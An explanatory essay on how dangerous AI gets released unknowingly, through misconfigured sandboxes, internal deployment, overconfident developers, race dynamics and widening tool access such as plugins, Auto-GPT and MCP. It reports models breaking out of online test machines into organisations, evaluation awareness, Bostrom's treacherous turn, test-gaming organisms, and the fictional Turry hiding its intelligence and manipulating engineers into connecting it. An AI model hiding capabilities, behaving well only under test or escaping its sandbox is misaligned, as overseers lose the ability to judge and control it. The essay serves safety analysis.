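# How people release dangerous AI without knowing it: ignorance and carelessness in deployment

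## What does it mean to release a dangerous AI unknowingly?

People release a dangerous AI system unknowingly when they let it act outside their control without knowing that it is dangerous, or without knowing that they have released it at all. A company may launch a product after underestimating what it can do. A tester may leave a machine connected to the internet when everyone believes it is offline. Someone at home may give an AI program the password to an email account without checking what else that password gives it access to. In these cases the system doesn't need to break through any safeguards, because people have already given it access.

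Until recently, releasing a dangerous AI unknowingly was mostly hypothetical. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, recalls in the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* that as late as 2025 some people dismissed work on containing AI models as guarding against "a sci-fi eventuality". Then Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had broken into three organisations from test machines that nobody knew were online. By September there were four such incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. More generally, *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a catalogue of incidents, lists 13 mishaps without an attacker for all of 2025 and 77 for the first ten months of 2026, though some of the rise may come from better reporting.

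### One model, more and more access

A model is a computer program that takes an input and produces an output. The models that matter most here take in text and write text. Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm asks one in a chat window why the March invoices don't add up. The model's answer may be wrong, and the bookkeeper may act on it, but the firm's accounts don't change until a person reads the answer, decides what to do and types in the change.

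Now the bookkeeper installs a version with a command line, the text interface through which a user tells a computer to run programs and to move or delete files. A command line is a tool, meaning software that a model can operate. The mechanics are fairly simple:

- The model writes a command in an agreed format.
- Ordinary software around the model (the "scaffold" or "harness") recognises the command, runs it on the laptop and pastes the result into the model's next input.
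- The model reads the result and writes another command, and so on until the task is finished or something stops the loop.

An agent is a model that runs in such a loop, taking many actions towards a goal without a person choosing each one. Nobody chose the forty steps towards the bookkeeper's goal of fixing the invoices, and one of those steps may overwrite a file that has no backup.

Next the bookkeeper connects the firm's email account, and the agent can write to customers in the firm's name. Then the agent gets the passwords stored in the browser, which open the bank, the tax portal, a supplier's ordering system and perhaps an old administrator account that the bookkeeper has forgotten. The model is the same one as in the chat window, but it can now reach more systems and change more in them.

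*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides access into affordances and permissions. Affordances are the resources and opportunities that a system's environment gives it, such as an email account. Permissions are its authorisations to use them, such as a rule that the agent may draft messages but not send them. The *Playbook* recommends limiting both to what the task strictly requires, an old rule in computer security called least privilege.

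So "dangerous" seldom describes a model by itself. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a database of 487 records, treats agent failures as failures of a whole system, in which the model's behaviour combines with credentials, tools, untrusted content and the authority that people have delegated. The bookkeeper who adds the bank password makes a familiar system far more dangerous, and probably sees this as a routine step.

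Long before the bookkeeper saw the model, its developer ran evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves. A common test of hacking skill is the capture-the-flag exercise, where the player must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The developer runs it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate what runs inside it from other systems. The developer also tends to switch off the safeguard classifiers, separate filters that check the model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous requests or actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that testers cannot accurately measure the model's capabilities with the filters on. The model can therefore be more dangerous during testing than when it is sold, and the safety of the test depends heavily on the sandbox having no way out to other systems.

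### Release comes in degrees

Researchers now describe the release of an AI model as a matter of degree, whereas in everyday speech a company "releases" a model on the day it announces it. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. *Beyond Release* (2025) adds that even when a developer publishes every component of a system, many people may lack the means to run it.

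Both works are about who can access the model. Unknowing release also depends on what the model can access, and the two can differ completely. A fully closed model can reach a stranger's server if it runs on a test machine with a live internet connection, whereas a chat model with a million users can reach one only through what those users do with its text.

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, defines deployment as putting a system into operational use and model release as making a trained model available to others. Neither definition covers a test machine that someone left online. A broader definition of release is more useful here, as any step that lets an AI system affect the world outside its developer's control.

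A public launch is the most obvious kind of release, but use inside the company comes earlier and attracts less notice. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, and that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview in house for at least six weeks before announcing it. Internal models often have access to things no customer's copy would get, including the company's code, training infrastructure and security controls, and staff sometimes use variants without the usual safety filters. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) had already warned that nobody governs this stage. Laws have since begun to cover it, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that a blurred line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment"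 could let a system already in use inside a company escape the rules altogether.

A release can also happen during a contractor's test for the developer or on a bookkeeper's laptop. Counts differ on which setting produces the most incidents. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) audited 22 incidents and found only one that arose in deployment. Twelve came from evaluations, six from a company's internal tests, and three from training or evaluation environments that had reached public services. In 19 of the 22, an environment meant to be isolated had open outbound access. By contrast, coding agents account for 67 of the 199 incidents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, and developers' evaluation environments for 30. The two counts don't really conflict, because the audit concentrates on loss of control, whereas the catalogue also includes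 attacks by outsiders on agents in daily use. Both include incidents from evaluations, so neither supports the idea that danger begins at launch.

### Four things a person may not know

A person who releases a system unknowingly can be missing quite different pieces of knowledge. All four examples are invented.

- What the system can do: a school installs a homework helper, unaware that it can also write working attacks on the school's own server.
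- How it will behave: an office manager knows that an assistant can delete files, but does not expect it to delete the archive to clear a "disk full" warning.
- What it is connected to: an engineer starts a hacking test on a machine that a colleague put back online last week.
- What harm could follow: a clinic lets an agent tidy the appointment calendar, unaware that the pharmacy prepares infusions from that calendar.

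*The Loss of Control Playbook* has technical names for the school's problem and the office manager's. Capabilities are what a system can do under ideal conditions, with enough resources and with testers who know how to draw the ability out. Drawing it out is called elicitation, and a test that does too little of it will underestimate the system. Propensities are what a system tends to do in real use. They are hard to measure because of evaluation awareness, which means that a model recognizes it may be in a test and so may behave differently there than it would elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that how models acquire abilities and why they behave as they do is often hard to predict "even for developers".

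The engineer's problem is different. It was a misconfiguration, meaning that a setting was not what the people in charge believed it to be, and somebody could have checked it. The clinic's ignorance is more about the pharmacy than the AI, so even an expert who knew the model perfectly could have made the same mistake.

Critch and Krueger made an earlier attempt to sort such cases in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They consider a more extreme kind of AI, which humanity could not survive and whose effect on the world it could neither stop nor reverse (they call AI with such an effect "prepotent"). Their first category is systems that no single team built. For the rest, they ask in order whether the team failed to recognise how powerful the system was or would become, whether it recognised the power but misjudged whether the system was aligned (compatible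 with human survival), and whether the system got out against the team's wishes. They class any remaining cases as voluntary. They also allow for ignorance that begins after deployment, since a system may become dangerous only once people are using it.

Because the questions come in that order, "accidental release" in their scheme covers only developers who already suspect the danger and then make a mistake, rather like the operators of a nuclear plant that melts down. But the engineer with the reconnected machine may know neither that it is online nor what the model would do with a connection.

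### Break-outs, deliberate release and theft

A system escapes when it gets past an actual barrier. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) contrasted escape with voluntary release and argued that reliable confinement would not be enough, because people have many reasons to release a system. They may want the profit, think confinement is wrong, be desperate enough to take the risk, or be confident, correctly or not, that the system is safe. In the last case the release is deliberate, but it is also unknowing if the confidence is misplaced. Whether a release is unknowing depends on what the person believed, which a signed launch plan does not establish.

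Deliberate release, in the darker sense, means that someone understands the danger and releases the AI anyway, out of malice or indifference. Theft takes the decision away from the developer, typically when someone copies the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025. A thief can also be ignorant of the danger. Critch and Krueger imagine hackers who use a stolen system without knowing what it is.

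Real cases mix these categories. Anthropic compared its own incidents with one at OpenAI, whose models had exploited an unknown flaw to leave a sealed environment. Anthropic stressed that Claude had used "an open path", but granted that the line between a model failure and an operational one is not perfectly sharp. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the testers had granted internet access on purpose, so they knew the model was connected but not how it would behave. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, therefore sort the year's failures by whether the main cause lay in the model or in the system around it, and name both for several of them.

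### Ignorance and carelessness

Whether ignorance excuses someone for causing harm depends partly on whether they neglected to find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates this with John, who presses a wall button that he thinks is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John's ignorance is a weaker excuse if he had thrown away the operating booklet unread, or ignored a sign above the button that said what it did. The philosopher Holly Smith calls such an earlier lapse a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant later.

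Carelessness here means skipping an easy check that the person could have foreseen needing. The engineer with the reconnected machine could have tried to load a public web page from it before starting the test. That takes well under five minutes, and anyone about to run attack software has an obvious reason to do it. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation.

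Sometimes a developer cannot discover a danger by testing a system before release. Critch and Krueger describe a group that deploys a powerful AI system that is safe only because it lacks some key ability. Around the same time, a second group publishes an algorithm, and the system learns of it and uses it to acquire the ability. If the algorithm was still unpublished when the first group decided to deploy, no test of the system at that point would have shown that it would become dangerous.

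Many cases fall in between. Thorough elicitation can take specialists weeks, so a developer who skips it to meet a launch date is omitting more than an easy check. That developer is taking a gamble and, unlike John, is aware of a gap. Critch and Krueger likewise distinguish a team that never tried to assess its system's power from one that tried and got it wrong. Carelessness can also occur without ignorance, as when the bookkeeper knows that the agent has the bank password but goes to lunch while it runs.

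Of the four things a person may not know, the connection is usually the easiest to check, so failing to check it is the easiest to call careless. Even then, hindsight makes the mistake look easier to avoid than it was, because the check that was missed had been one item on a long list. Verifying a test environment with two hundred settings, at five minutes each, takes about two working days, and somebody has to decide before every run whether to spend that time.

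## Why would anyone let a dangerous AI out by mistake?

For a long time, a common reply to worries about dangerous AI was that its makwould keep it in a "box", a computer with no way to affect the outside world. Writers on AI risk therefore spent a lot of effort on whether a very intelligent system could escape through a security hole or by persuading someone to help. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy covered this debate in their survey *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities).

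In a 2016 post that drew on that survey, Sotala listed reasons people might release a system voluntarily. Sotala argued that even perfect containment achieves little if another group later builds a similar system and releases it.

Most of the motives on Sotala's list don't require anyone to be wrong about the danger. One is profit. Sotala expected large, established companies to hesitate before putting an AI in charge of anything important, because a malfunction could ruin them, but thought this hesitation would give start-ups a reason to try. Even after a software glitch lost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 2012, financial companies still trusted trading programs with enormous sums. Another motive is moral belief, since a designer who comes to see the system as something like a child may feel that it deserves its freedom. A third is desperation. Someone who is dying, or losing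 a war, might release a system they fully expect to be dangerous because a small chance of rescue is better than none.

Sotala also described a case in which nobody releases the AI from confinement. Officially, it only advises a company, but its advice has always been right, and no manager wants to risk their job by going against it. The AI then runs the company through its managers, though its connections have not changed.

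In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) sorted the ways an AI can become dangerous by stage (before or after deployment) and by cause (on purpose, by mistake, from the environment, or through the system's changes to itself), which gives eight classes. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, later used this scheme as the starting point for its own classification of causes.

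Two of Yampolskiy's eight classes are labelled "by mistake", and both are mostly about faulty design. Before deployment, the mistakes include bugs, goals that don't match what the designers wanted, and a failure to make the system accept correction. After deployment, the same faults show up in use, or a user gives a badly thought-out command. Neither class covers a laboratory that releases a dangerous system by mistake. The closest case is a system held safely in a laboratory until hackers or activists free it, which Yampolskiy classifies as "on purpose". He considered deliberately malevolent AI the worst danger because someone who wants a harmful system can build all the other faults into it.

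Teams that release a dangerous AI without knowing it have often made a design mistake, failed to notice it, and then released the system on purpose because it seemed safe.

### Confidence that the system is safe

A team will confine an AI system only if it takes seriously the possibility that the system is dangerous. Sotala observed that in 2016 AI researchers used no confinement safeguards and connected many systems directly to the internet. That was reasonable, because nothing they had built was close to general intelligence. But it also made open connections normal practice, so somebody would later have to notice that the practice was no longer safe. Sotala hoped that researchers would add safeguards once they felt a system was becoming more general, and thought this would depend on the safety culture of the field and of the particular group.

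A revised list in Sotala, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), adds criminal and terrorist motives and distinguishes two kinds of confidence. A team may think that the system is too weak to do harm, or that its values are good enough to keep it from doing harm. The school with the homework helper made the first mistake, and the office manager whose assistant deleted the archive made something like the second.

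The two beliefs need different evidence. Testers can show that a system is too weak to be dangerous only by trying thoroughly to elicit its capabilities. They mostly have to judge its values by watching how it behaves, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that this can mislead them.

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario in which AI gradually comes to control cars, robots and weapons over several decades. A driverless truck drives into oncoming traffic, a drone fires on civilians, and investigators trace both accidents to poor judgement by the software. Smarter versions have fewer accidents, so engineers conclude from good data that smarter AI is safer. Then a research group builds a much more general system and tests it in a sandbox, where its behaviour improves as its intelligence increases.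 Anyone who still objects has to explain away the excellent test results and a long record of false alarms, so the researchers let the system out.

Good behaviour in a sandbox doesn't show that an AI is safe. In a passage that Muehlhauser (2021) quotes in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, Bostrom argues that a sufficiently intelligent system with harmful goals would have as much reason to behave well there as a harmless one, because people would be more likely to release it if it did. Bostrom calls the later change in behaviour a "treacherous turn".

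A system can pass its tests without any pretence and still be dangerous. Bostrom also imagines a system whose goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first it can only do this by giving good answers and earning money, and everyone is pleased with it. Later it becomes able to do it by implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. The earlier tests accurately showed how the system behaved at the time, but they couldn't show what it would do with an option it didn't yet have. Giving a system more access also creates new options, so an assistant's good record in a chat window is weak evidence of what it will do with a bank password.

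Muehlhauser found a real case from about twenty years earlier, in software far simpler than today's models. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms and wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. He measured every mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they encountered the test's inputs, which never varied. Varying the inputs helped only partly. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking lineages over time and removing any organisms that would have out-replicated their ancestors. The organisms had no plans, but deleting those that failed the original test was enough to leave a population that passed it and still did what Ofria was trying to prevent.

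### The engineers who connected Turry

The best-known story about letting an AI out by mistake is probably Tim Urban's, on the blog Wait But Why (2015). A 15-person start-up called Robotica builds Turry, a machine that writes marketing cards by hand and improves with practice. When the engineers ask Turry what else would help, it asks for more examples of casual English. The easy way to supply them is to connect Turry to the internet, but Robotica, like every other AI company in the story, has a rule against connecting any self-learning AI.

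The engineers persuade themselves to connect Turry to the internet for an hour. It is the most promising thing they have ever made, and their competitors are close behind. They believe it is still far below human intelligence and that they can always disconnect it afterwards. A month later, every human is dead, and Turry is turning the Earth into paper, pens and copies of itself.

The engineers' discussion depends on hardly any of the assumptions that the ending requires about how fast an AI could improve and what it could then build. The engineers know the rule and the reason for it, but they make an exception because it seems small. In Sotala's terms, they act from competitive pressure and confidence that the system is too weak to matter.

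Later in the post, Urban reveals that Turry was already superintelligent when it made the request, had hidden this, and had worded the request so that the engineers would agree. That makes the story partly an escape by persuasion. Still, Turry only had to ask for something plausible, and the engineers came up with the other reasons for agreeing themselves. They were also more careful in one respect than the real researchers Sotala described a year later, because they had a rule against what Turry asked for, even though they broke it.

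### The argument in four premises

None of these writers sets the argument out in numbered steps, but their points fit together roughly like this:

1. Someone will build an AI system that could do serious harm if it had access to the outside world.
2. Confinement costs time, money or usefulness, so developers will confine the system properly only if they believe it is dangerous.
3. Some developers will wrongly believe that it is safe.
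4. One release can be enough to cause the harm.

If all four are true, a dangerous AI is likely to get out eventually, even if it never breaks through a barrier and nobody intends harm.

**Someone will build it.** How convincing this claim is depends on how much harm counts as "serious". Models that can break into companies already exist, as Anthropic's 2026 disclosure showed. A system that could kill everyone, like Turry, remains speculative. Sotala argued in 2018 that the claim doesn't require anything so extreme, because a system could do enormous damage with one or two "crucial capabilities", such as cyberwarfare or biological warfare, even if it were mediocre at everything else. How capable it would have to be in those areas depends on the world's defences.

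Whether developers confine an AI depends largely on whether they believe it is dangerous. But they also isolate software for practical reasons, such as keeping test results clean, so some systems will be in a sandbox even if nobody fears them. More importantly, believing in the danger doesn't guarantee confinement. In most of the incidents in the audit described earlier, somebody had seen a reason to isolate the system, but it wasn't isolated. Sotala's list omits such cases because it covers only voluntary releases.

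**Some developers will be wrong.** This is probably the strongest of the four reasons. A developer can be wrong about the system's abilities or its values, and favourable test results can support either error. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong, as the arithmetic below shows.

**One release can be enough to cause disaster, though often it isn't.** An engineer who finds a test machine online can unplug it, but a developer who has published a model's weights cannot get the copies back. Robotica's engineers disconnected Turry after an hour, and the story only works because an hour was long enough. So the argument that one release is enough is much stronger for releases that nobody can reverse, or that nobody notices until the damage is done.

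### Wouldn't developers be careful anyway?

Developers have their own reasons to be careful, but self-interest only protects against dangers they can see. A harmful release would drive away customers and bring lawsuits, and developers have to live in the same world as everyone else. Sotala partly accepts that these reasons matter, predicting that established companies will hesitate. Robotica's staff had every reason to want to stay alive, but they didn't see the danger.

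A subtler version of the objection relies on institutions more than on individual developers. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because drug development has many later stages meant to catch such problems. Society can still do well when individuals are too optimistic, as long as something later in the process filters out their mistakes.

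Armstrong names three areas where the filters tend to be missing: rare but extreme disasters, activities with little regulation, and new technologies. Future AI belongs to all three, though Armstrong excludes the AI of 2016. One of Armstrong's examples is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous. When critics challenged it, the researchers cited internal reviews and reviews by colleagues with similar priorities, procedures designed for ordinary research problems. The drug comparison is even less reassuring for a test machine left online. A new drug goes through years of trials before it reaches a patient, but there may be no further stage of testing before an AI on that machine reaches a stranger's server.

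The other main objection is that developers may become more cautious as AI becomes more capable, and there is some evidence for this. AI companies now try to run hacking tests in sandboxes, which hardly anyone saw the need for in 2016. But caution depends on how capable a system seems, which can lag behind how capable it is. In Bostrom's story, caution even shrinks as capability grows, because for years each smarter system really is safer than the last. More caution on average also isn't enough if the least worried developer can release a system alone.

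### Why ten careful developers can be worse than one

Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, did so, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this example to introduce a general problem: when any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic member effectively decides for the whole group.

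Their model is easy to apply to AI. Suppose that several developers have similar systems, and that releasing one has some true value for the common good, which is negative if the release does more harm than good. Nobody knows the true value. Each developer makes an estimate, which equals the true value plus a random error, and releases the system if the estimate is above zero. Call the chance that a single developer wrongly releases a harmful system *p*. If there are *n* developers and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and so:

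P(at least one releases) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose the true value is −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. A developer then releases the system only if their error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. With five developers, the chance of a harmful release rises to 58%, and with ten it rises to 82%.

No developer in this example is greedy or reckless, and each makes the right decision 84% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare the problem to an auction in which the winner tends to overpay, because the winner is the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. The average estimate can be very accurate, but that doesn't help when each developer acts on its own estimate. If the ten developers pooled their estimates and acted on the average, the chance of a harmful release would drop from 82% to less than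 0.1%.

Developers could also require a higher estimate before releasing. To bring the risk for ten developers back down to 16%, each would have to release only if its estimate were above about 1.1, instead of above 0. Even with this higher bar, if the true value were +1, at least one of the ten would still release more than 99% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues work out the best bar for a more general case, in which the true value is uncertain, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.54 for two developers and about 1 for four.

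The result depends on how large the harm is compared with the errors. If the true value were −3, ten developers would have only a 1.3% chance of a harmful release, since almost nobody makes an error that large. But even a catastrophic release may be hard to recognise as a bad idea. Armstrong argues that because there is very little data on rare disasters, people rely on theoretical models and reach wildly different conclusions. If the typical error is enormous, then a harm of "−1" can be enormous too.

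A blog post titled *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history is full of people who were right to act alone, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and that telling everyone to defer to the group would further slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues had already accepted that the historical record leaves it unclear whether more deference would have done good overall, though they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. A commenter on the post replies that some inventions can now do irreversible damage, which was rarely true of earlier ones. This suggests reserving the higher bar for AI releases that cannot be reversed.

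The model has a more serious limitation here because it treats every release as a decision. Bostrom and colleagues note that most of their remedies require people to recognise the kind of situation they are in. An engineer who believes a test machine is offline doesn't estimate the value of releasing anything, so a higher bar for release wouldn't prevent the accident. The formula still applies, though, with *p* as the chance that a machine is accidentally online during a test run and *n* as the number of runs. If one run in a thousand has an open connection, and the runs are independent, a developer who does a thousand runs has a 63% chance of at least one accident.

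### When everyone makes the same mistake

Developers read the same research, hire from the same universities and often use the same tests, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent. One contractor's error can reach several labs at once, as happened in 2026. In a note to an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) acknowledge that real decision-makers will probably have overlapping information, and that allowing for this would make their model far more complex.

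A simple version gives a feel for it. Keep the true value at −1 and the standard deviation at 1, but let some of each developer's error come from a source that affects all of them equally. The chance that at least one developer releases the harmful system is then:

| Developers | Independent errors | Half of the variance shared | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |
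| 10 | 82% | 54% | 16% |

With fully shared errors the curse disappears, because ten developers who always agree are effectively one developer. But the average number who release the system is still about 1.6 out of ten, as in every other column. When errors are independent, those releases usually come one or two at a time, and the developers who held back can warn the others. When errors are fully shared, no one releases the system 84% of the time, and all ten release it the other 16%, which leaves no developer to object.

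The remedies also work less well when people share the same errors. Pooling ten copies of the same estimate is no better than having one. The higher bar of 1.1 would also block more beneficial releases. One with a true value of +1 would go ahead only about 45% of the time, because the group would no longer have ten independent chances to clear the bar.

The shared error discussed so far was as likely to make developers too cautious as too bold. Shared optimism is worse. If every developer overestimates the value of release by 1 on top of the random error, a single developer has a 50% chance of releasing the harmful system, and if there are ten developers whose errors are otherwise independent, at least one is almost certain to release it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this optimism as a separate problem from the curse because it can mislead even a lone developer. In Bostrom's sandbox story,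 a whole industry makes the same mistake after concluding from experience that smarter systems are safer.

### When developers race each other

The curse arises even if all the developers care only about the common good. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, look at what happens when they also want to win. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI:

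- Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum.
- Each team chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's level of safety is also the probability that its AI works without disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

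The teams also have a degree of "enmity", which measures how much they would mind another team's success. At the maximum, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own.

As one would expect, disaster is less likely when there is less enmity between teams and when skill matters more than cutting corners. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only the weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

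Surprisingly, the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Suppose two teams have maximum enmity and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose complete safety and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own, the risk is 33%. If both know both capabilities, it is 42%. Without this information, a team can't tell whether skipping precautions would change who wins. But a team that knows it is weak can see that it needs to take risks to win, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions.

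The information in question is about who is ahead, so this isn't a case for keeping developers ignorant of danger. The teams in the model know exactly how much risk each cut in safety adds, which is unrealistic. They take that risk knowingly, so they are poor examples of unknowing release. Real developers have to find out how risky a system is by testing it, and a race gives them a reason to cut the testing short.

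## How did AI systems get connected to the internet and other software?

Developers connected AI models to the internet openly, over about five years, mostly because connected models are more useful. When they explained why they thought the new access was safe, they usually said that the model was too weak to do much harm or that the connection was too narrow. Both reasons become less convincing as models improve and connections widen.

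### How text becomes an action

A model can act only through the software around it, such as the bookkeeper's command line. *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of an early way to connect ChatGPT to other software, noted that a model by itself can only "emit text".

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example of such software. OpenAI trained a version of its model GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. At each step, the model received the question, the text of the current page and a few other details. It then had to write one of ten commands, such as "Search" followed by a query. Anything else it wrote had no effect but still counted towards a maximum number of actions.

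Today's tools work in much the same way. Suppose the bookkeeper asks an agent to chase an unpaid invoice:

1. The email connector gives the agent's software a list of tools, such as "search messages" and "send message", with a description of each.
2. The software adds this list to the model's input, along with the bookkeeper's request.
3. The model writes a line of text that names "send message" and fills in an address, a subject and the wording.
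4. The software recognises the line as a tool request. Depending on its settings, it either asks the bookkeeper to approve the message or goes straight ahead.
5. The connector logs in with the bookkeeper's stored credentials and passes the message to the email service, which sends it.

The email service receives a valid request from the bookkeeper's account and usually can't detect that a model wrote it. If the address is wrong, only the bookkeeper's approval, if the software requires it, and any limits built into the connector are likely to prevent the mistake, and developers have since loosened both.

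### Connections that could mostly only read

WebGPT had live access to the web during both training and use. Nakano and colleagues thought the risk was "very low", because the browser could only send search queries and follow existing links, and the model seemed far too weak to gain further access that way. If the model could also fill in forms, they wrote, it could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) would probably reinforce this behavior.

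They concluded that as models become more capable, developers should need stronger proof of safety before giving them web access, "even at train time". This demanding standard is useful for judging what came next.

OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023. Its own browsing plugin could fetch web pages but not submit forms, and its code tool ran programs in a sandbox without internet access. OpenAI accepted that this made the code tool less useful, but called it "the right initial tradeoff". The bigger change was that ChatGPT could use other companies' services, including Expedia, Instacart and Slack. Each company decided which actions its plugin would offer.

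OpenAI also published a summary of its testers' findings. Without safeguards, plugins could send fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions, misuse the information they received and carry out prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in text it reads. OpenAI restricted some risky behaviour in response and released plugins to a small group of users first. It also said that users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT launched. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1* warned at the time that connecting language models to the internet and to programs like Gmail brought new risks.

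### Auto-GPT and the missing approval step

OpenAI could control how quickly it introduced its own plugins, but not what other people built with its models. On 30 March 2023, a week after the announcement, a developer called Significant Gravitas posted a program called Auto-GPT on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Digital Trends' *What is Auto-GPT?*. A user gave Auto-GPT a goal, and the program repeatedly prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 to work towards it, with access to the internet and stored files. Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* page called the program one of the first examples of GPT-4 "running fully autonomously".

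Auto-GPT also had a "continuous mode" that ran without asking the user for approval. A forum post, *Auto-GPT open sourced disaster*, quotes the developer's warning that this mode was "potentially dangerous" and might "carry out actions you would not usually authorise". The warning ended with "Use at your own risk", so users had to work out the risk themselves.

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote that the language models of the time had little or no agency, but that Auto-GPT had shown how people could turn them into systems that pursue goals. He expected competition to favour more autonomous systems.

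Some researchers were much more careful. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) describes a test of a web agent on live sites. The researchers noticed that the agent could take harmful actions, so they checked every action by hand before it ran. Checking by hand is practical in an experiment, but it would remove most of the reason for using an agent at work.

### Models that operate a screen

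Until late 2024, developers usually had to build a separate tool for each thing they wanted a model to use. On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released a test version of "computer use", which let its model Claude operate ordinary programs. The software sends Claude a screenshot, and Claude calculates how far to move the cursor and writes a command to click or type. The software carries out the command and takes another screenshot. In principle, this gives a model access to almost any program a person can use, even if the program's makers never intended an AI to use it.

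Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* assesses the risks in some detail. The company had kept Claude off the internet while training it for computer use. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, Claude scored 14.9%, compared with about 70–75% for people. Anthropic concluded that its existing security (level 2 on its own safety scale) was enough for the model. It also warned about prompt injection, since anything on the screen could contain malicious instructions. While Anthropic was recording demonstrations, Claude made some harmless mistakes. It accidentally stopped a screen recording, losing the footage, and once left a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

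The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (2024) that Anthropic didn't supply the computer for its Computer Use feature. Each developer therefore had to decide how well to isolate it. Anthropic described the feature as "cumbersome and error-prone" in its launch post, but reported that companies such as DoorDash and Replit were already trying it on tasks with dozens or hundreds of steps. Axios' *Bots venture beyond the text box* (2024) noted that the launch put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, which was thought to be working on something similar.

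### A common plug

About a month later, on 25 November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to other software. An MCP "server" is a small program that offers tools for a service such as Google Drive or Slack, and any AI application that follows the standard can use it. In *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, the company wrote that even the best models were "constrained by their isolation from data". MCP was meant to reduce that isolation, which writers on AI risk had once hoped would keep people safe.

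MCP made connecting models to other software much less work. If each of *M* AI applications needs its own connector for each of *N* programs, developers have to write *M* × *N* connectors. With a shared standard, they need only about *M* + *N* pieces of software. For five applications and 200 programs, that is 205 instead of 1,000. David Soria Parra, who helped create MCP, said in a talk reported by the Agentic AI Foundation that people adopted it because writing the same connectors over and over was miserable. That work had also limited what models could reach, although nobody had designed it as a safeguard.

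Anthropic's announcement of the Model Context Protocol contained no risk assessment. The protocol's specification requires AI applications to get a user's explicit consent before using any tool, but it also states that the protocol "cannot enforce" its security principles. According to a draft submitted to the IETF, the main standards body for the internet, the specification has no binding security requirements. Either way, safety depends on thousands of separate developers and on what users agree to.

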